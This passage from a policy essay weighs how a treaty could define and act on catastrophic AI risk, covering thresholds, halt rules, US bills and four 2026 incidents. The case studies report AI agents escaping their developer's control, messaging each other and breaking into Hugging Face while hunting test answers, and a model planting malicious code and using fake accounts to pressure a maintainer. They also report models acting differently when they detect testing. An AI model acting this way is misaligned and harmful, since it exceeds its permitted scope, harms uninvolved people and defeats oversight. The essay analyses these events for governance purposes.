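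Smaller incidents can test parts of a risk model, such as how often phishing succeeds. Assessors can also vary each assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. If the estimated risk stays over the limit under every reasonable assumption, as the estimate for public access did in most versions of the cyber calculation, a body can act with some confidence. If a slight change in one number reverses the conclusion, the body knows what to investigate next but has no firm basis for a ban. Using several risk models with different structures would also help, as it does in weather forecasting. Two models might produce different estimates of a risk but still show the same safeguard reducing it most.

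A developer can easily manipulate a risk estimate because small adjustments multiply. Suppose a pathway has five steps, each with a 30% chance, so the overall chance is about 1 in 410. If the developer puts each step at 20%, the overall estimate drops to about 1 in 3,100. Each of the five changes looks like a reasonable difference of opinion, but together they cut the estimate by a factor of more than seven. Leaving out a pathway is even easier, and harder for an outsider to notice.

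Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use outside assessors and have each one estimate only one step. An assessor who sees only one step would find it difficult to steer the overall estimate. An international body could go further and publish its own list of pathways, with a cautious default value for each step. A developer could then replace a default only by producing evidence. The defaults would sometimes be too pessimistic, and developers would lobby hard over them, but the debate would be public and would happen before anyone knew which model it affected.

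Nobody currently has all the information needed for a good estimate. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about who wants to carry out attacks and which targets are vulnerable. Governments may well refuse to share that intelligence with an international body. The body could ask them for only a range for the number of likely attackers. It would have to trust that range without being able to check it.

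### The case for and against risk thresholds

The strongest reason Koessler and colleagues give for a risk threshold is that it concerns harm to society, while compute and capability thresholds can catch models that would never hurt anyone. This advantage depends on how accurate the risk estimates are. If they are poor, even a precise risk limit may reflect what society cares about less well than a well-run capability test.

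A risk threshold can also apply the same standard to different dangers. Without a common unit, a company might spend heavily to prevent cyberattacks while tolerating a much greater biological risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would help with this even without a threshold. The threshold adds an obligation to act on the estimate, which can lead to a bad decision if the estimate is poor.

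Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to discover a risk and then decide that it is acceptable. The company may instead be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk to fit the limit, which is less visible. On balance this still seems an improvement, because an auditor can examine an estimate much more easily than a company's private sense of what is acceptable.

A risk threshold lets developers replace today's safety measures with cheaper or better ones, as long as they stay below the threshold. But regulators then need far more expertise, because they have to judge whether an unfamiliar measure reduces the risk as much as the developer claims. A new international body would probably struggle with this for years.

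The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, but reply that estimates should improve as researchers collect data on near misses and smaller harms, and that until then risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For example, crossing a threshold might oblige the company to notify a regulator or run more tests. Two years later, the workshop's experts still had no agreed way to validate a risk model, so this caution remains justified.

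Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has countless uses, and its makers cannot foresee or prevent all the bad ones. The reply is that the law already limits which consequences someone is responsible for. A treaty could cover single events that cause large-scale harm and exclude, for example, the effects of job losses. People will disagree about where to draw that line, but an outcome-based definition needs one too.

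The remaining objection is that setting a limit requires a value judgment. Governments have to decide how many deaths to risk for the sake of new medicines and economic growth, and they will disagree. Shipping regulators avoided this problem by estimating aviation's benefit for each death it causes, measured by company revenue, and applying the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

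Koessler and colleagues answer persuasively that companies already make this choice whenever they release a model, without telling anyone what risk they have accepted. Governments can improve on this without agreeing on the ideal number. They could start with a limit that hardly anyone would defend exceeding, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 1,000 people, and lower it as the estimates improve.

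## Deciding when a body may act before harm

A limit on capability or probability identifies dangerous models, but a treaty also has to specify how early the body may act and how much evidence it needs. Two treaties could define catastrophic risk identically, yet one might let the body stop a model on reasonable suspicion while the other required it to wait until an attack was days away.

### Weighing the two errors

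Suppose a body is considering whether to halt a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *L* the resulting loss, *f* the fraction of that loss a halt would prevent, and *C* the cost of the halt. The expected loss is *pL* without a halt and *C* + *p*(1 − *f*)*L* with one. The halt is worth its cost when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

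*p* × *fL* > *C*

The body should act when the probability of harm multiplied by the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of acting. In a hypothetical case, a halt costs $10 billion and would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss. The avoidable loss is $500 billion, so the halt is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2%.

The threshold is only 2% because a false alarm wastes $10 billion while a miss costs $500 billion. About 49 out of 50 halts ordered at exactly that probability would turn out to be unnecessary. A body would need a lot of political support to survive that record, even if every decision had been right.

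The rule assumes that someone can put a price on every loss, including deaths, and that the halt works as expected. If attackers could switch to a rival's model that was nearly as good, the halt might prevent only 5% of the loss, and the threshold would rise to 20%. The cost of the halt should also include what defenders lose, since they may be using the same model to repair their software.

The probability that justifies acting also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the developer's home country would bear the whole $10 billion but suffer only 5% of the losses from the catastrophe. A government that considered only its own interests would wait until the probability reached 40%. This is one of the better arguments for giving the decision to an international body, though it also suggests that host governments will resist.

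Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty for the rule, which treats the decision as final even though a body can often halt a model for a while and learn more. Suppose the developer is about to publish the weights, and a month's delay would cost $1 billion and let testers find out for certain whether the danger is real. If it is, the body orders the full halt. The expected cost is $1 billion plus *p* × $10 billion, and the expected benefit is *p* × $500 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.2%, a tenth of the original threshold. It is worthwhile at such a low probability because nobody can recall published weights. If the model stayed on the company's servers and was unlikely to do the damage within a month, testers could do their work while customers went on using it.

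A rule based on averages can't cover human extinction, which needs its own limit on probability. Such a rule relies on later good decisions to make up for earlier mistakes, which is impossible when a mistake is permanent.

Disputed probabilities are a problem even when the loss is finite. If one team estimates 0.5% and another 5%, the rule supports a halt under the second estimate but not the first. It also supports a halt if the body uses the simple average, 2.75%, but not if it uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), 1.6%. If both teams are equally credible, the body should use the simple average, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But a developer that could bring in a third team with an estimate of 0.1% would lower the average to 1.9%. The treaty should therefore fix in advance who makes the estimates and how the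 body combines them.

### Allowing for lead time

A correct decision can still come too late if the body needs months to carry it out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a measure of a dangerous capability doubles every four months and the body needs six months to act. In those six months the measure grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the trigger must be set at about 35% of the dangerous level (1 divided by 2.8). The table shows how the trigger changes with the time needed and the rate of growth.

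| Time the body needs | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the dangerous level | 77% |
| 6 months | 35% | 59% |
| 12 months | 13% | 35% |
| 18 months | 4% | 21% |

The time needed runs from when a model reaches the trigger to when the halt takes effect. If testers examine models every three months, a model may pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The time needed then rises from six months to nine, and the trigger drops to 21%. An international body may also need time to persuade the host government to enforce its order.

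A body that has to hire its experts first will take even longer. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on a US bill, that a government can't build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months, so it should start well before it expects to need that expertise.

The calculation works only for a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and it may stay at zero until shortly before the capability matters. In the simulated network attack, the average number of steps completed was rising well before any model finished, while the success rate was still zero.

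As with a safety margin on a test score, reaching 35% of the dangerous level should only let the body prepare, by running tests and drafting an order. Preparation also shortens the time needed for a halt. If it cuts that time from six months to one, the trigger for the halt itself can be set at 84% of the dangerous level.

### Foreseeable, material, significant and imminent

Laws usually express these choices in adjectives rather than percentages. Their exact meaning varies between legal systems, but roughly:

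- A *foreseeable* risk is one that a competent person could have anticipated. The harm need not be likely.
- A *material* risk is large enough to affect a reasonable person's decision.
- A *significant* risk is more than slight. In practice the word overlaps with "material", and a court may or may not read it as a stricter test.
- An *imminent* risk is one of harm that is about to happen.

Unlike the other terms, imminence concerns time. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of finishing a biological weapon with a model's help, but needs another eight months. The risk is foreseeable, material and significant on any ordinary reading, and the cost-of-error rule could easily justify restricting the model now. But the risk isn't imminent, and by the time it is, the group may have learned everything it needs from the model.

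A drafter can define "imminent" according to the time left to prevent the harm. Section 13 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act does something close to this. It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove them. If an AI body's ordinary procedures took six months, a catastrophe five months away would count as imminent under similar wording.

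### Anthropic's draft bill

The public dispute over imminence began in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to exceed California's floor of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

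The draft's general definition of catastrophic risk requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk, as quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). The power to stop a model also requires that the catastrophe be imminent and, according to Novara Media, that no alternative could prevent it. Using a broad definition for scope and a narrower one for a halt makes sense, but the draft gives the government few options short of a halt.

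The developer could pay for its own independent evaluation, and the evaluator would have to report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The department would then present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). It would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

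Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft requires the judge to weigh the cost of acting but not the harm of leaving the model alone, which is the avoidable loss in the cost-of-error rule. A sensible judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the department has to prove a catastrophic risk to get that far, but one more sentence in the draft would fix the omission.

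Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model, because it stops state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This reliance on Congress seems the draft's worst feature after the imminence condition, given how quickly the simulated network attack went out of date as a test.

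### The company's reasons

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it. The company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and accepts that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said that the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

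According to Cimino, the bill leaves the government's national security powers and export controls in place. This is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's and TechSpot's accounts, in which no other agency could suspend a model. To avoid the same ambiguity, an international treaty should say whether a government can still stop a model when the body declines to.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, where it is reasonable to weigh harms against benefits before acting. Mowshowitz thinks the government should take a frontier AI model down first and argue about it afterwards, because a mistake may be permanent. Mowshowitz adds that even the workplace law allows a temporary court order without notice to the employer.

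The company's fear of abuse has some basis. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order followed warnings that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained help with cyberattacks. Anthropic disagreed with the order and argued that perfect safeguards are probably impossible for any developer. Bullock takes no side on whether the order was wise, but criticises the government for improvising with powers written for other purposes and denying the company due process.

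Mowshowitz and Bullock both conclude that a formal power would be better than an improvised one. That seems right, and it addresses much of Anthropic's concern. A court can review a temporary halt within a few weeks, which protects the developer from a long abuse of power without requiring the government to win its case before it can stop the model's use.

### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, as summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for government to have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model that carries a "significant risk" of catastrophe. It sets no general requirement that the harm be imminent.

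The framework lists four violations that would let an agency act. Three are procedural, such as failing to publish a required report. The fourth occurs when the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation shows that a model poses a significant risk even with its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

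Anthropic offered court enforcement as one of several possible safeguards. If a risk was imminent, the agency might impose a provisional remedy first, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Imminence was therefore a reason to let the government act faster in the June version, but the October draft made it a condition for blocking a model at all. The June version is a much better template for a treaty because it still allows action, though slower, on a risk that is serious but not yet imminent.

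Anthropic presented the June framework as a range of options and said governments could start with a lighter approach. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also defended waiting, arguing that laws written before the risks are clear may impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. The company therefore first supported laws that required disclosure, and hoped to use the resulting evidence to design more precise ones. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules too early, but a weaker one against an emergency power, whose use depends on the evidence available at the time.

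### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three other proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversees evaluations and the government can block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what someone has to show before the government can block a model. The table includes both of Anthropic's proposals for comparison.

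| Proposal | What someone must show | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | An imminent risk above the floor, with no alternative to blocking | The Commerce Department, in court |
| Anthropic's framework, June | One of four violations, including a finding of significant risk | The agency, which can rely on the evaluator's finding |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standard to compare it with | Probably the government |
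| MONITOR Act | That the model deserves approval before release | In effect, the developer |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | That the model meets government standards; to block it on other grounds, that it is unacceptably dangerous | The developer for the standards, the Commerce Secretary for the danger |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier discussion draft. Bullock found that the draft let the regulator penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate. A developer that let the auditor in might not have had to change anything. A treaty that provides for inspections should state what happens if an inspection finds a problem.

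Binding standards make the government's task easier because an official can show that a developer broke a rule without predicting a catastrophe. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory, government-set standards and for independent evaluation before models are deployed inside or outside companies. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to that request. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and have models tested before either kind of deployment. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, in addition to acting on their level.

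The MONITOR Act's licensing gives the government the most power, since a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. But licensing before release doesn't address models that are dangerous while still inside the company, and an understaffed regulator could delay harmless models for months. A new international body would probably be understaffed for years, so it should reserve licensing for a small class of releases, such as publishing the weights of the most capable models.

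Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At a hypothetical rate of one doubling every four months, a capability would grow about 23-fold in that time. But the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. A treaty could likewise bring a temporary emergency power into force first and the full system of standards later.

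### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for AI. If testers can't establish whether a model has a dangerous capability, the developer may proceed if the government bears the burden, but must wait if the developer bears it.

A treaty also has to specify what the body must prove before it can act. Many courts decide ordinary disputes by whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If a judge applied that test to the catastrophe, the body could not act until the probability of catastrophe passed 50%. In the invented example, this would rule out every halt where the probability is between 2% and 50%, although all of them would be worth their cost. The body should instead have to prove that the *risk* is at least a stated level. A judge can find it more likely than not that a model carries at least a 2%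 risk of catastrophe, even though the catastrophe itself remains unlikely.

It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the developer when a step is irreversible, because a wrong approval then does permanent damage and the developer holds most of the evidence about its model. When the body wants to halt a service that people already use, the burden should be on the body, because it could otherwise easily shut down a company it disliked. The body could still impose a short halt on weaker evidence if it has to make its full case soon afterwards.

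### Matching the power to the evidence

The cost-of-error rule also shows why a body should have several powers instead of one. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a $5 million inspection would reliably reveal a real danger in time for a halt. The inspection would be worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 50 for an immediate halt. No real inspection is that reliable, but one that found only a tenth of real dangers would still be worthwhile at about 1 in 10,000. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten about the risk may therefore agree on an inspection.

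One possible set of powers follows. The periods are illustrative.

| Evidence | What the body may do | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the early-warning level, or an employee makes a credible report | Require the developer to notify it and hand over documents | When the developer has answered fully |
| A single successful test, an unexplained incident or a refusal of access | Inspect the model and run its own tests | After 60 days |
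| Testers cannot rule out the dangerous capability | Delay publication of the weights, or limit access to vetted users | Weights: when the developer meets stated conditions. Access: after 90 days, unless the body renews the limit |
| Independent testers confirm the capability, and there is a credible route to harm above the floor | Halt use or further training | After 30 days, unless a panel of judges confirms the halt |

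An international body has no federal court to turn to, so the treaty would have to set up the panel of judges in advance. The body should also be able to go straight to a halt when the evidence justifies it. If inspectors had to spend 60 days on tests first, a developer could publish the weights in the meantime.

If the body has only one team's results in an emergency, it could be allowed to order a halt of about a week while a second team repeats the test. This will sometimes stop a harmless model, and the developer's customers will bear the losses. A treaty might compensate them from the industry levy that funds inspections, which would make governments less reluctant to use the power.

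Even powers that place little burden on developers, such as inspection, carry risks. A government with influence over the body could repeatedly send inspectors to a rival country's companies, learning their secrets and wasting their time. Anthropic's June framework would require an agency to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and would let a developer challenge a remedy through a fast judicial review. Both ideas would work for an international body, particularly if it had to publish how often it inspected each country's developers.

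### When the powers should end

A halt may become unnecessary because the developer has added better safeguards or potential victims have repaired their defences. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover a single state that wants to leave.

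Finke considers a cap on training compute that governments would raise in steps as the danger fell. A good condition for raising it would accurately reflect whether anyone has dealt with the danger, even when companies work hard to satisfy only its wording. It would also leave states enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these four criteria in that order, assuming that governments take the danger about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s.

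A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the danger may outlast it. Developers who expect the cap to lapse could also spend the time preparing to resume at full speed. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments may disagree with its overall estimate, so the council might do better to decide whether researchers have solved specific safety problems. Finke recommends combining the approaches. The cap would last for a fixed period, and an organisation founded at the start would then set the conditions for relaxing it.

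An order against a single model needs shorter periods and can state from the start the conditions for lifting it. For example, the body might lift a halt once independent testers have failed to get around the new safeguards in a set number of attempts. Automatic expiry suits halts to existing services because it forces the body to keep justifying them. It would be dangerous for orders that block the release of model weights, since a deadlocked council would allow the release by default. A developer under such an order should have a right to a fresh hearing, perhaps every six months, so that the body can't ignore its evidence.

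States will also want to be able to withdraw from the treaty itself. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match its members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up. That notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, and Finke warns that construction could become faster.

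The same notice period may be too short for the body, since one that needs six months to act would still be preparing its response when the state left. Governments could reduce this problem by keeping any halt already in force binding for a year after withdrawal, although a state determined to leave might well ignore the halt.

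## Testing the definitions on four events of 2026

In 2026, four events raised the question of whether an AI system posed a catastrophic risk, although none of them killed anyone. For each event it is possible to work out which definitions would have applied, on what date, and whose evidence an international body would have needed. The comparison uses these clauses:

- Capability: the developer's own published threshold and, for comparison, OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks applied to every company
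- Realised harm: a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- Foreseen harm: California's wording, which requires a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on that scale, arising in one of the ways that SB 53 lists
- Probability: a model that adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such an incident, the same limit as in the power-grid example

OpenAI's High threshold is a convenient common standard because it requires no estimate of harm. A model meets it if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

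### Two similar models in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first offered it only to a limited group of industry partners, because it was so good at computer security tasks. About a week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which reports that the model succeeded at expert-level security challenges 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these challenges before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

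OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. It also finished the exercise, but there were too few attempts to show that either model was better. Both models seem to meet OpenAI's High threshold. A simulated network may not count as "reasonably hardened", but GPT-5.5 also did well on tasks based on real software flaws, which the other half of the threshold's wording covers.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when the company announced Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version that advanced cyber abilities "could pose serious risks" but left the threshold for later. Version 3.0 dropped the category on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic still restricted the model voluntarily. But a body that relied on developers' own thresholds would have had authority over GPT-5.5 and not over Mythos Preview, which was probably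 at least as capable.

The realised-harm clause clearly didn't apply to either model. It is harder to judge whether the foreseen-harm clause did. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the simulated attack showed that both models could do something like that, but not whether a billion-dollar attack was a material risk.

The cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues allows a partial test of the probability clause. It implied that letting anyone use a model like Mythos Preview would add about a 1 in 380 chance a year of a billion-dollar attack. If their multipliers for release apply equally to every kind of attack, the added chance is about 1 in 660 for a public model with safety filters, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 1 in 80,000 for a model that only vetted users can reach, which is within it. Even if newcomers to large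 attacks succeeded as often as existing attackers, the figure for vetted users would be roughly 1 in 1,500, still just within the limit.

A probability-based definition could therefore have justified treating two equally capable models differently, because different people could use them. The developers' thresholds treated them differently only because one company had not written a threshold. The calculation appeared on 20 July, more than three months after Anthropic's announcement, so in April nobody could have said whether either model exceeded the limit.

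### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold them.

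The technical report that OpenAI later published describes several earlier warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the messages were in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity on the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
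| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI linked it to the breach the next day and informed Hugging Face |

The breach was over by 19 July. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It then rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

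Nobody died, and the damage was clearly far below $1 billion, so the realised-harm clause did not apply. The foreseen-harm clause might have applied, because the agents had evaded their developer's control, which is one of the routes SB 53 lists, and had reached a company whose models many others download. If they had tampered with those models, the damage could have spread widely. But SB 53 does not attach a number to "material", so a regulator and OpenAI could reasonably have disagreed about whether the clause applied.

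OpenAI's High threshold clearly covered the models, since the agents had carried out a whole attack on a real company. But a High rating would have changed little, because it restricts only deployment and OpenAI had no plans to deploy the prototype.

Only a Critical rating would have mattered, and whether the prototype deserved one is a close question. One half of that threshold covers a model that devises and carries out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, "given only a high-level desired goal". The agents' goal was to solve a test, and they worked out the rest themselves. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, because the agents got in partly with login details that users had left exposed online. OpenAI later described Astra as the first Critical model, which implies that it thought the prototype fell short.

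To apply the probability clause, someone would have had to estimate before July how likely a test was to escape and how much damage the agents might do. No one appears to have published either estimate, and only OpenAI could have made one at the time.

### An attack during a government test

Later the same month, AISI had a similar problem in its own cyber exercise, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

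In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the volunteer who ran the project to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

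AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. These conditions explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 with Mythos 5, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so 21% is not a sound estimate of the model's general rate of misconduct. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic still considered the conduct severe.

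AISI, whose 2026 post is titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, then looked into why the model had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

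Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. All of the replays were simulated, and a model that suspects this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often, and they think Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 may have improved partly because it is more aware of being tested.

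Capability-based definitions fit the incident badly because they classify a model by what it can do, whereas AISI reported what a model would do without being told to. OpenAI's High wording would have covered Mythos 5 because of its cyber skills, as it would have covered Mythos Preview in April, but it would have done so even if the model had behaved perfectly. Anthropic still had no cyber threshold. Its threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on access and reliance, so a failed attack in a test does not settle whether Mythos 5 had crossed it.

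The realised-harm clause did not apply, and it is again uncertain whether the foreseen-harm clause did. Malicious code in a popular project can reach everyone who installs it, so large losses are loosely foreseeable, but this attempt failed and the answer depends heavily on the project's reach. AISI had the evidence on 28 July and published it on 4 August. On the probability clause, AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

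AISI's part in the incident also exposes a gap in the state laws, which place reporting duties on developers. In this case a government tester was running the model, and someone other than Anthropic discovered what the model had done.

### Anthropic's research threshold

The last event involved no attack. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a company to describe its risks to investors. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how one paragraph about AI-accelerated research changed:

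- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

The day before that last amendment, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. In it, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

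The two statements are compatible because the threshold can be met in two ways. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, but it is also enough for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. The word "expect" means the threshold can be met before the doubling appears in test results. This is useful because the research behind a result is finished by the time anyone measures it, but nobody can check the finding without seeing the forecasts.

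METR, an outside group, saw some of the evidence when it spent 11 weeks between August and October examining research at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

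A threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so the public evidence does not show whether Anthropic had reached it. Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies use the same limit, based on the rate of progress. Companies would measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This would have removed the differences in wording between companies, but not the disagreement over which benchmarks to count.

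Anthropic held most of the missing evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Zinner, the redactions included the forecasts for future models on which the November finding rested. Competitors would probably have wanted to see those forecasts, as would any international body that had to decide whether the finding was right.

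The timing is uncertain too. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, Anthropic announced the crossing almost four months late, which amounts to nearly eight months of progress at double the usual pace.

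On Anthropic's evidence, its own threshold clearly applied from 10 November. A stricter capability-based definition, which requires a particular model to perform a stated task, would not have applied, because the company did not name a model that could perform one. This difference matters for a treaty because a body with authority over "models" may lack authority over a company whose research is speeding up.

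The harm-based clauses did not apply because faster research is not a harm, and SB 53 does not list it among the ways a model can contribute to one. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. This was the closest anyone came in these events to a timely judgement of probability, but it did not include a number. Some people would call a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe low, though it is ten times the limit used here.

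The announcement's appearance in a document for investors is also odd. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that hides a risk from investors can face lawsuits, which is a good reason to believe the disclosure. But investors may well like to hear that a company's research is accelerating, so the admission was not entirely against Anthropic's interest.

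### The answers side by side

In the table, "undecidable" means that the wording and the evidence available at the time would have supported either answer.

| Event, with the main evidence | Developer's own capability threshold | OpenAI's High cyber wording | Realised harm | Foreseen harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (test results, April) | Yes | Yes | No | Undecidable | Undecidable |
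| Claude Mythos Preview (AISI's tests, April) | No, as none existed | Yes | No | Undecidable | Undecidable |
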